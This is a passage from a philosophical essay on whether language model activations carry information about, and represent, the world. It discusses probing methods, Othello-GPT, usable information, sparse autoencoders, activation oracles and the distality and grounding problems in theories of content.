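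A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a separate weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For one prompt, this is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. For Lisbon, the loss is about 0.07 bits if the probe assigns "Europe" a probability of 0.95, 1 bit if it assigns 0.5, and 4.3 bits if it assigns 0.05. Harding counts a probe as successful if its average loss on the prompts we set aside is below some threshold.

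Testing a probe on new prompts rules out success by memorisation. If every prompt produces a different activation, a probe could memorise the label for each one, but that wouldn't help with cities that weren't in its training data. Harding connects this with the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that a correlation be exploitable, which means, among other things, that it holds for a single reason and not by coincidence. Success on new cases is good evidence that there is such a reason.

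### From low loss to information

Harding's Information criterion says that a set of activations bears information about a property Z if and only if we can find a successful probe for Z. The argument for the "if" comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. We want to know the mutual information I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), but H(Z|h) depends on the true probability of each label given each activation, which we don't have. The probe gives us an estimate of those probabilities, and its expected loss splits into two parts:

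expected loss = H(Z|h) + average divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones

This divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore an upper bound on H(Z|h), and it follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

If half of our cities are in Europe, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees at least 0.8 bits of mutual information. Harding cites *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) for a proof of the bound. Zhu and Rudzicz say that an ideal probe would give the mutual information exactly, but that it is intractable. In practice we also have to estimate the expected loss from a finite test set.

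Whether a loss is low depends on H(Z). If 99% of our cities were in Europe, a probe that ignored the activations and always assigned "Europe" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.08 bits. But H(Z) would also be 0.08 bits, so this loss would not guarantee that the activations carry any information about Z.

The guarantee also applies only to a low loss. A high loss may mean that the activations carry little information about Z, or that we chose the wrong kind of probe. Harding's criterion requires that a successful probe can be found, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

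### Why a single activation isn't informative by itself

Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, because mutual information relates two quantities that vary, and a single activation is one fixed list of numbers. If h always had that value, like the door sensor stuck on "open", I(Z;h) would be zero. Harding therefore thinks it is misleading to say that the activation for "Lisbon" carries the information that Lisbon is in Europe.

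A single activation can still be informative in a derivative sense, relative to a way of decoding the pattern it belongs to, such as a successful probe. Harding defines the information that one activation bears relative to a probe as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. For two labels, this ranges from −1 bit, when the probe assigns each label a probability of 0.5, to 0, when it assigns one label a probability of 1. If it assigns one label 0.95, the value is about −0.29 bits.

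This measure depends only on how confident the probe is. Suppose we label Lisbon "Europe" and Tbilisi "elsewhere", and the probe assigns "Europe" a probability of 0.95 for both. Both activations score −0.29. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out an alternative that also uses the correct label. It compares the probability the probe assigns to that label with the probability it would have assigned without seeing the activation. If half the cities are in Europe, Lisbon scores log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.9 bits, and Tbilisi scores log₂(0.05/0.5), or about −3.3 bits. Tbilisi's score is negative because the probe would have done better by ignoring the activation. The two measures are useful for different purposes. Harding wants to be able to say that an activation bears definite information about a property and yet is wrong about it, and a score that falls whenever the probe is wrong would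 make that harder to say.

### Othello-GPT

The most discussed probing experiment uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4". Nothing told the network that the tokens named squares on a board or that discs changed colour. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

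They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25%. If a typical square is empty 53% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be black or white, its entropy is about 1.47 bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to entropy, an error rate of 1.7% leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty. The activations therefore carry at least about 1.3 bits of information about such a square.

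Linear probes did much worse, with error rates of at least 20%. At the layer where the nonlinear probe did best, the linear probe's error rate guarantees only about half a bit of information. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board internally, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. The network encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Black and white alternate moves, so converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is and reversing the answer on every other move, and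 no weighted sum can do this.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without supervision, they matched activations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that the models had learned very similar board features. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, reports that other researchers have found the same kind of board encoding in models trained on chess.

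### Places, dates and hidden states

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models with up to 70 billion parameters that, unlike Othello-GPT, are trained on ordinary language. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, along with the names of places in the United States and New York City, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines. They then trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of each input to predict latitude and longitude for the places and dates for everything else.

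Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For the largest model, the scores were 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.36 for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

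Gurnee and Tegmark raise a good objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a feature for each country but no information about where the countries are. A linear probe could learn from its training labels that the feature for Japan goes with one latitude and the feature for Kenya with another. It would then place every town near the middle of its country and score well, even though the countries' locations came from the labels and not from the model's activations.

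To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then used them to predict where those places were. They measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, so lower is better and chance is 0.5. The error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far from chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others, but at the wrong distance. For New York, with whole boroughs left out, the error was 0.43, close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence that the model encodes locations in its own coordinates and the probe learns how to convert them. They also say the model may have a hierarchy of regional features that cross borders.

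In both experiments the researchers had to guess which properties the model might encode. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) had a theory that predicted these properties in detail. They trained small transformers on tokens from artificial processes with hidden states. One process emits 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 with equal chance, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point can work out the probability of each state. If the first digit is 0, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 0 and a 1/3 chance that it was random. If the next is also 0, the first must have been random.

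According to the theory, an ideal predictor would keep track of these probabilities, which Shai and colleagues call belief states. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the network's 64-dimensional activations onto the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

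Belief states also contain more than the network needs to predict the next token. In the example, someone who has just started watching thinks that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. So does someone who has seen 0 and then 1, but the second person also knows that the next digit is random and that another 0 and 1 will follow it. For a different process with many pairs of belief states that give the same next-token prediction, the distances between activations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much better than those between next-token predictions (0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from every layer to find this structure, because the final layer had lost some of it.

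Later work has found information about more properties in activations. *AdaptiveK* (2025) summarizes studies in which linear probes detected sentiment, political ideology and the state of a game, as well as place and time. Dubois describes a 2025 study which found that activations at the prompt carry information about general attributes of the whole response that follows.

### Does the probe do the work?

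A probe is a trained network, so it may compute a property instead of finding it in the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations and has learned the rules of Othello from its own training. This probe could compute the colour of each square even if Othello-GPT had no representation of the board.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same probes on a control task, for which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. These labels have no pattern, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task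 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech, but much better at learning randomly assigned labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its high part-of-speech accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo's representations than the linear probe's.

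*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks to test probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another computation. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where perfect discrimination is 1 and chance is 0.5.

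Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that to estimate mutual information, we should use the best probe we can find, however complex, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations carrying the information, since no probe could learn to predict labels from an input that carried no information about them. They also see no reason why a probe should be bad at memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results for a new kind of probe. It scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but another test suggested that it was the most selective. The control task is based on the false assumption that activations can't contain the information needed to predict random labels.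 Activations contain information about which word the model is processing, and the word determines its label.

I think Pimentel and colleagues are right about mutual information, but this doesn't answer the objection. Goldstein and Levinstein's imagined probe would show that Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board, but a list of moves carries that information too.

### Why information is cheap

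The data processing inequality makes this precise. If f is any function, then

I(Z;f(s)) ≤ I(Z;s)

Processing an input can destroy information about Z but never add any. With fixed weights, an activation is a function of the input, so it can't carry more information about the board than the moves do, or more information about a city's latitude than the city's name does. Pimentel and colleagues also argue that almost none is lost, because activations are lists of real numbers and two different sentences will practically never produce the same ones. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the two carry the same information about every property.

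This makes mutual information a poor measure of what a network has achieved. By the same argument, the activations of an untrained Othello-GPT carry as much information about the board as those of a trained one. If carrying information about latitude were enough to represent it, the string "Lisbon" would represent latitude before any network had processed the string.

Real probes don't behave as the theorem describes. Pimentel and colleagues compared the multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a simpler system that ignores context, in 11 languages. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's. But their estimates for BERT were higher in only five of the languages. They attribute the results in the other six to the difficulty of extracting the information with limited data. They suggest that research should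 focus on this "ease of extraction", though they think it is hard to measure and don't attempt to do so.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition in the same year. Suppose that you intercept an enemy's encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of decoders. H_V(Z|h) is the lowest expected loss that any decoder in V can achieve from h, H_V(Z) is the lowest it can achieve with no input at all, and

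I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

If V contains every possible decoder, this is the mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders, it can be much smaller. For example, if two units are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is whether they differ, the units together carry 1 bit of information about Z. But a linear probe can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 0.5, so the units carry no linearly usable information about Z. The colours in Othello-GPT are hard for a linear probe to decode for the same reason.

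Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because decryption creates no new information in Shannon's sense but makes existing information easier to use. Usable information describes the effect of Othello-GPT's layers much better than mutual information does. The moves determine the board, but a linear probe can't extract the board from the moves, because the board depends on which discs have changed colour. A linear probe can, however, read the board from the trained network's activations. The probe is too simple to apply the rules of Othello, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves.

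Xu and colleagues show that R² in linear regression is, apart from a scaling factor, a special case of usable information, so Gurnee and Tegmark's scores measure how much information about location a linear decoder can extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort the extraction takes. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe to compress them. A complicated or slow-learning probe makes the total message longer, even if its final accuracy is high.

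This suggests a reply to the objection that information is too easy to find: information matters only if it is in a form that the rest of the network can decode. On this view, V should contain the decoders available to the later layers. Usable information is relative to an observer, but the observer here is another part of the same network, and what it can decode doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. The view therefore doesn't bring back the interpreter that informational theories were meant to avoid.

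It is hard to say what belongs in V. Harding treats probes as proxies for how later layers might decode a property, and suggests that they should be linear and as small as possible. This gives control tasks a purpose that Pimentel and colleagues overlook. If the later layers couldn't be memorising labels word by word, a probe that does so isn't a good proxy for them, however tight its bound. Harding treats both constraints as defeasible and leaves the full membership of V open. The later layers of a transformer are highly nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that they can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code may contain a lot of total information but little that a given decoder can use. I would still start with linear probes, because when one succeeds, the probe is unlikely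 to have computed the property itself.

### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

Researchers can only use a probe to test for a property they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation, because they are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then look at the texts on which each feature fires and work out what those texts have in common.

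*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a feature found in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, on phrases like "the coloured bridge in SF" and on pictures of the bridge. This shows that it is sensitive to the bridge, but a feature for bridges in general would pass the same test. The researchers therefore also tested whether it was specific, and found that it reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present. These tests correspond roughly to the two conditional probabilities in Usher's account, the probability of the state given the thing and the probability of the thing given the state.

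A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can't learn geography from them, which Gurnee and Tegmark feared a probe might do. But it is still unclear whether its features are the model's own. Beckmann and Queloz list several known problems: features may fail to generalise to new data, one feature may split into several or absorb part of another, and some may reflect only statistical accidents. They add that researchers have proposed solutions.

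An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, with some further training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles that, after training on a range of tasks, can answer questions quite unlike those they were trained on. Goldstein and Levinstein group oracles with sparse autoencoders as unsupervised methods, and suggest that both partly answer the worry that probes impose their own structure. This seems wrong for oracles. Developers train them on activations paired with written answers, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), and that is supervision. An oracle is also far more powerful than an ordinary probe. If an activation encodes only that the prompt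 mentioned Lisbon, the oracle can supply "Portugal" itself.

One kind of case avoids this problem. *Activation Oracles* tests oracles on models whose further training adds information to their activations that the prompt doesn't state. The oracle's own training included no activations from such models. If the further training introduced the information and the oracle's weights don't contain it, the oracle's answer must depend on the activations. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits activations to the information in the input only if the weights are fixed. When we compare models with different weights, their activations can also carry information about how the models differ.

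Oracles are also unreliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* notes that they often answer even when their confidence is low, and describes a study in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles can also fail to detect particular concepts, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies. So an oracle's failure to report a concept is no better evidence that the concept is absent than a probe's failure to detect it.

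### The premise that probes support

The informational argument for representation in language models has two premises. The first is that their activations carry information about the world. The second is that a state represents something if it carries information about it, perhaps with some further conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representation is a matter of carrying information, there is "no special barrier" to language models representing the world. Probes support only the first premise. A successful probe shows that, across a given population of inputs, a given set of activations reduces uncertainty about a property by at least a certain amount. If the probe is simple, it also shows that a simple decoder can use the information.

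Dretske has a stricter requirement, that a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that certain. An exact activation may well meet this requirement for the Othello board, because it almost certainly determines the moves, and the moves determine the colour of every square. But a probe sorts activations into types, such as all those it classifies as "mine" for a given square, and even the best linear probe for Othello-GPT is wrong in 0.4% of cases. Activations of this type therefore don't carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that the square is "mine".

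Usher's account fits the evidence better, and under it probes can do more than show that there is some information. Suppose a state of Othello-GPT is an activation that the linear probe classifies as "mine" for a certain square. This state occurs in nearly every position where the disc on that square belongs to the player whose turn it is. It occurs in only about half of the positions where the disc is black, because black is to move in only about half of them. The disc being "mine" is therefore more likely to trigger the state than the disc being black, so the probe helps us choose between these two candidate contents. But the state's content could also be that the moves so far leave the disc "mine". In legal games this is true exactly when the disc is "mine", so no probe can distinguish these two contents.

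## Whether activations are about text or about the world

Unlike a list of legal Othello moves, a news story or an email can be wrong about its subject. When the text and the facts come apart, an activation follows the text. This suggests an argument that activations are never about the world:

1. Facts cause people to write text.
2. Text causes activations.
3. Once we know what the text is, the facts make no further difference to the activations.
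4. A state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection with.
5. Therefore, activations represent text.

The third premise is an example of what philosophers call screening off. Let F be the fact that a river flooded, R a report that it flooded, and A an activation that a probe classifies as "flood". R screens off F from A if

P(A | R and F) = P(A | R) and P(A | not-R and F) = P(A | not-R)

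If R is the whole prompt, a language model with fixed weights meets this condition, because it computes the same activations from the same prompt whether or not the river flooded. The fourth premise is a rough statement of Usher's account, so anyone who accepts that account has to explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose the river had an even chance of flooding last night. The local paper's report is right 90% of the time, whether or not it flooded, and the activation matches the report 95% of the time. The activation matches the fact if the report is right and the activation matches it (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855), or if the report is wrong and the activation doesn't match it, so that the errors cancel (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). So the activation matches the fact 86% of the time. By the rule we used for the door sensor, it carries about 0.71 bits of information about the report but only 0.42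 about the flood.

On Usher's account, the activation therefore represents the report, which triggers it with a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the flood. If the paper wrongly reports a flood and the report triggers the activation, the model has made no mistake, because the activation correctly represents that the paper reported a flood.

The same problem arises when the middle link is not text. Artiga and Sebastián raise it for the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. A face affects this region through earlier structures such as the thalamus, so the region's activity normally depends more closely on activity in the thalamus than on faces. Usher's account then implies that the region represents the thalamus. This is the distality problem, the problem of explaining why a state would represent a distant object, such as a face or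 a flood, rather than a nearer link in the causal chain.

If the argument about text is sound, then a person looking at a friend has a mental state about their own thalamus. That is absurd, so the fourth premise must be wrong, at least for people. It is unclear whether correcting the premise so that human mental states are about faces would also imply that activations are about floods.

### Roche and Sober's theorem

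Roche and Sober examined whether any theory of this general kind could avoid the problem. They call a causal theory purely probabilistic if it determines a state's content only from the state's possible causes and the probabilities that relate them to the state. They then set two tests.

In the disjunction test, X and Y never occur together, but each sometimes accompanies the state. To pass, a theory must imply that the state represents X, not Y or the disjunction X-or-Y. In the distality test, a distant cause leads to X, X leads to a nearer cause, and the nearer cause leads to the state. Each cause makes the later steps in this chain more probable and screens them off from the earlier ones. The theory must imply that the state represents X, not the distant or nearer cause. Both tests are lenient, because a theory passes if it gives the right answer for even one set of probabilities, however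 unrealistic.

The table covers eight basic theories. Two of them are equivalent, because X raises the probability of a state if and only if the state raises the probability of X, so they share a row.

| A state represents X if and only if | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain, given the state | Fails | Fails |
| the state is certain, given X | Passes | Fails |
| X and the state make each other more probable | Passes | Fails |
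| X is more probable, given the state, than any rival is | Fails | Passes |
| the state is more probable given X than given any rival | Passes | Fails |
| the state raises X's probability by more than any rival's | Passes | Fails |
| X raises the state's probability by more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

No theory passes both tests. Roche and Sober also built 240 hybrids by joining the conditions, half with "and" and half with "or", and none of these passes both tests.

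The one theory that passes the distality test is in effect Lloyd's, on which a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. On this theory, a state can represent a more distant cause X instead of a nearer one if X is more common. In Roche and Sober's example, the state raises the probability of X from 0.25 to 0.68 and that of the nearer cause from 0.15 to 0.63. But the theory always fails the disjunction test, because a dog-or-wolf is always more probable than a dog if both animals sometimes accompany the state.

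The condition that the state be more probable given X than given any rival is Usher's best-trigger condition. The proof that it fails the distality test rests on an equation that follows from screening off. For the flood, it is

P(A|F) − P(A) = [P(A|R) − P(A)] × [P(R|F) − P(R)] / [1 − P(R)]

The left side is how much the flood raises the probability of the activation. The right side is how much the report raises it, multiplied by a fraction that is less than 1 unless a flood makes the report certain. In our example, the report raises the probability by 0.45 and the fraction is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, so the flood raises the probability by only 0.36. As long as papers fail to report some floods, the flood can't be the better trigger.

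Usher's other condition, that the state be the best indicator of its content, doesn't help, because an extra condition can't restore a content that the best-trigger condition has already ruled out. The hybrids that join their parts with "and" fail for the same reason. Those that use "or" fail because at least one of their parts allows a wrong content, and adding alternatives can't rule it out.

Roche and Sober consider three ways out. Weakening the theories, so that each gives only a necessary or only a sufficient condition, doesn't produce one that passes both tests. Neither does switching to a standard measure of correlation or to average mutual information, which by the data processing inequality can't be greater for the flood than for the report. They see some promise in the remaining option, which is to change how we measure the support that a state gives to a possible content. One measure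 that passes both tests squares the probabilities before subtracting:

P(X | state)² − P(X)²

Roche and Sober don't recommend this measure. They ask why we should square the probabilities and not cube them, and they show that it fails a harder disjunction test, in which X and Y both make the state more probable. Feature D from the dogs and wolves example is such a case, scoring 0.37 for dogs but 0.76 for dogs-or-wolves. The measure also gives the wrong answer in our flood example, with 0.49 for the flood and 0.65 for the report. It can favour a distant cause only when that cause is more probable, given the state, than the nearer one. Still, Roche and Sober think the research should continue, because one measure's success on the original tests suggests that better ones may exist.

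Another approach is to rule out nearer causes as candidates for what a state represents. Eliasmith stipulates that a state can't refer to something if a computation inside the system explains the statistical connection between them. Under this rule, the face area couldn't represent the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián object that the rule doesn't exclude nearer causes outside the system, such as the light from a face. It wouldn't exclude a prompt either, since a prompt is outside the network. They also object that the rule excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. Excluding text by definition would also exclude too much, because if BERT has a state with the content *noun*, that state is about a word.

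Artiga and Sebastián suggest appealing to function, because a state might have the function of representing something distant even though a nearer cause matches it better statistically. They add that it would then be unclear what the notion of information contributes to the theory.

### Many wordings for one fact

The example has so far assumed that the newspaper has only one way to report a flood. A real newspaper might print that the river burst its banks, that homes are under water or that the lower town is impassable. A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that this kind of variety could solve the distality problem.

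Suppose that flood reports use ten wordings equally often, and that each triggers the activation 95% of the time. Given the activation, the probability of a flood is still 0.86, but the probability of any particular wording is only 0.095. But as Roche and Sober reply, the flood may not be more probable than the disjunction of all the wordings. Here it isn't, because the probability that the text uses one of the ten, given the activation, is 0.95. The suggestion also relies on comparing the probabilities of contents given the state, and a theory that does this fails the disjunction test.

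Varying the wording doesn't help Usher's account. Each wording triggers the activation with a probability of 0.95, which is still higher than the flood's 0.86. Because the ten wordings tie, none is strictly the best trigger, so on this account the activation represents nothing.

The variety of wordings may nevertheless explain why networks have states that respond to many of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that there are vastly more ways to express a state of the world than there are states of the world. A network could predict text by memorising the sequences it has seen or by keeping track of the situations that explain them. Keeping track of the situations takes fewer parameters, and the difference grows with the number of wordings per situation.

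In 2018, the philosopher Peter Schulte proposed a solution to the distality problem that relies on a similar kind of variety in perception. As Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Schulte starts from constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state steady while the sensory input varies. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows, and a sheet of paper looks white both outdoors and in a dim room. A state that tracks the ball's size corresponds to the ball's actual size rather than to any one retinal image.

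Schulte adds that a state represents the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. This condition is meant to exclude the reading that the state represents a long disjunction of retinal images. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them.

Garson makes three objections. First, the appeal to constancy is a narrower version of an idea that Dretske published in 1986, and Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it. Dretske required only that several kinds of input lead to the same internal state, so a state might respond to the look, sound or feel of a rattlesnake, whereas the standard constancy mechanisms work within a single sense. Garson allows that Schulte may have wanted a theory of perceptual states alone, but thinks a more general theory is better. Second, the naturalness requirement is ad hoc, because it just stipulates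 that the content isn't disjunctive. Third, the immediacy requirement addresses a different problem. Schulte imagines bugs that turn red when they eat potassium, and asks whether a toad's state represents a red speck or a potassium-rich snack. Garson replies that we already agree in this case that the state is about the bug, and are only asking which property it attributes to the bug.

Garson prefers Dretske's way of ruling out the disjunction. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can also learn new signs of them, such as a smell. No finite list of stimuli specifies what the rat's state responds to over time, because the rat can always add to the list, but the snake stays the same as the stimuli change.

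Language models seem to have something similar. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which found that a concept activates the same core features in English, French and Chinese. Circuitry specific to one language handles only the final translation. Users can also add new signs. If I write in a prompt that "the parcel has arrived" will mean that the river has flooded, and the model follows this stipulation, its activations may come to respond to the phrase as they do to an ordinary report of a flood.

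This counts against treating any particular wording or fixed list of wordings as the content, but it doesn't rule out the content *the text says that the river flooded*. Schulte's preference for natural causes favours the ball's size over a jumble of retinal images, but it doesn't clearly favour the flood, because a single short phrase covers every wording in every language. Consistent responses to paraphrases don't favour the flood either, because every paraphrase says the same thing. Better evidence would be an activation that still tracked whether the river had flooded when the text was wrong, for example because the model gave less weight to reports from an unreliable source.

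### Text-only models and contact with the world

A related objection is that a text-only model has no contact with the world, so its activations couldn't be about the world on any theory. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) assert a blunt version in *Incentives or Ontology?*, that transformers model only statistical associations among tokens. The best-known version is Stevan Harnad's (1990) symbol grounding problem, the problem of explaining how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, and not just the meanings that people give them.

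Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Harnad's main illustration, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, and looking them up never seems to connect any of them to what they stand for. They argue that language models have the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a second illustration in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, and its replies seem to have meaning only for the people who read them. Bender and Koller think the deception would fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult.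 Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that current models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they consider a harder version in which nobody notices the switch.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that the octopus carries information about the catapult, since the octopus can predict what the islanders will say about it, but they find it unclear whether the octopus meets the other conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. They make several replies to the general objection.

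Activations can be connected to the world by a long causal chain. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes activations in a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people depend on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. A language model depends on human writers for its connection with the world, but this doesn't mean that its states have meaning only because a human interprets them.

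Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that language reflects the world in its form as well as in what people use it to say. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order in which they happened, and words for closely related things tend to occur close together. A network can learn from these patterns without being told what the words mean. The signals the octopus receives are therefore not entirely arbitrary.

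The long chain from cats to an activation shows that the activation could be about cats, but not that it is about cats rather than the text about them, because that text is on the same chain and nearer the activation.

For some activations, however, the textual candidate is weak. When Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the name of a place, the activations carried information about its latitude because a great deal of earlier text had shaped the weights. Once the weights are fixed, the name still screens off the latitude from the activation. But the prompt included nothing about latitude, so *the text says that this place is far north* is no longer a plausible content. The names of northern places also have little in common as strings. The best textual candidate is probably some pattern in the training corpus, such as which words tend to appear near each name. That pattern might match the activations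 better than latitude does, but it would probably be much harder to state.

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that a representation doesn't always have to be caused by what it represents. In an example they borrow from Stampe, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings a storm. The barometer's reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. Similarly, an activation might represent the result of tomorrow's election after the model reads today's polls, since voters' preferences affect both the polls and the result.

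This is a good reply to the demand for a causal path from the represented thing, but it makes the distality problem harder. The air pressure screens off the storm from the reading, so the equation for the flood applies here too, with the pressure in place of the report. The pressure matches the reading better than the storm does. Allowing common causes therefore adds candidates for what the reading represents without helping us choose among them.

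Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable model could infer what lies behind its text, as scientists infer microscopic causes from observations. An octopus that intercepted enough writing about machine learning might conclude that researchers and computers exist. They concede that direct evidence of explicit hypotheses in language models is limited, but they cite as support Shai and colleagues' experiment, in which the network's activations tracked the probabilities of hidden states.

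Those probabilities depend only on the tokens and the process that produces them. If the process is fixed, the activations must match some property of the token sequence at least as well as they match the hidden state. But we would struggle to say what the relevant token sequences have in common without mentioning the hidden states. The experiment therefore supports content beyond the text better than a report of a flood does, because such a report has an obvious textual description.

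Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, which their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. Ruyant is asking what a whole model represents for its users, as one might ask what a city map represents, so the argument doesn't defend the textual reading of activations. A model could represent appropriate text in this sense and still have internal states that are about rivers.

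### Images, tools and independent sources

The models behind current chatbots can take images as well as text. They can also use tools, such as web browsers and code editors, and take the results as further input. Goldstein and Levinstein call the grounding objection fragile because, even if it succeeds against text-only models, it may not apply to models that process images with much the same architecture.

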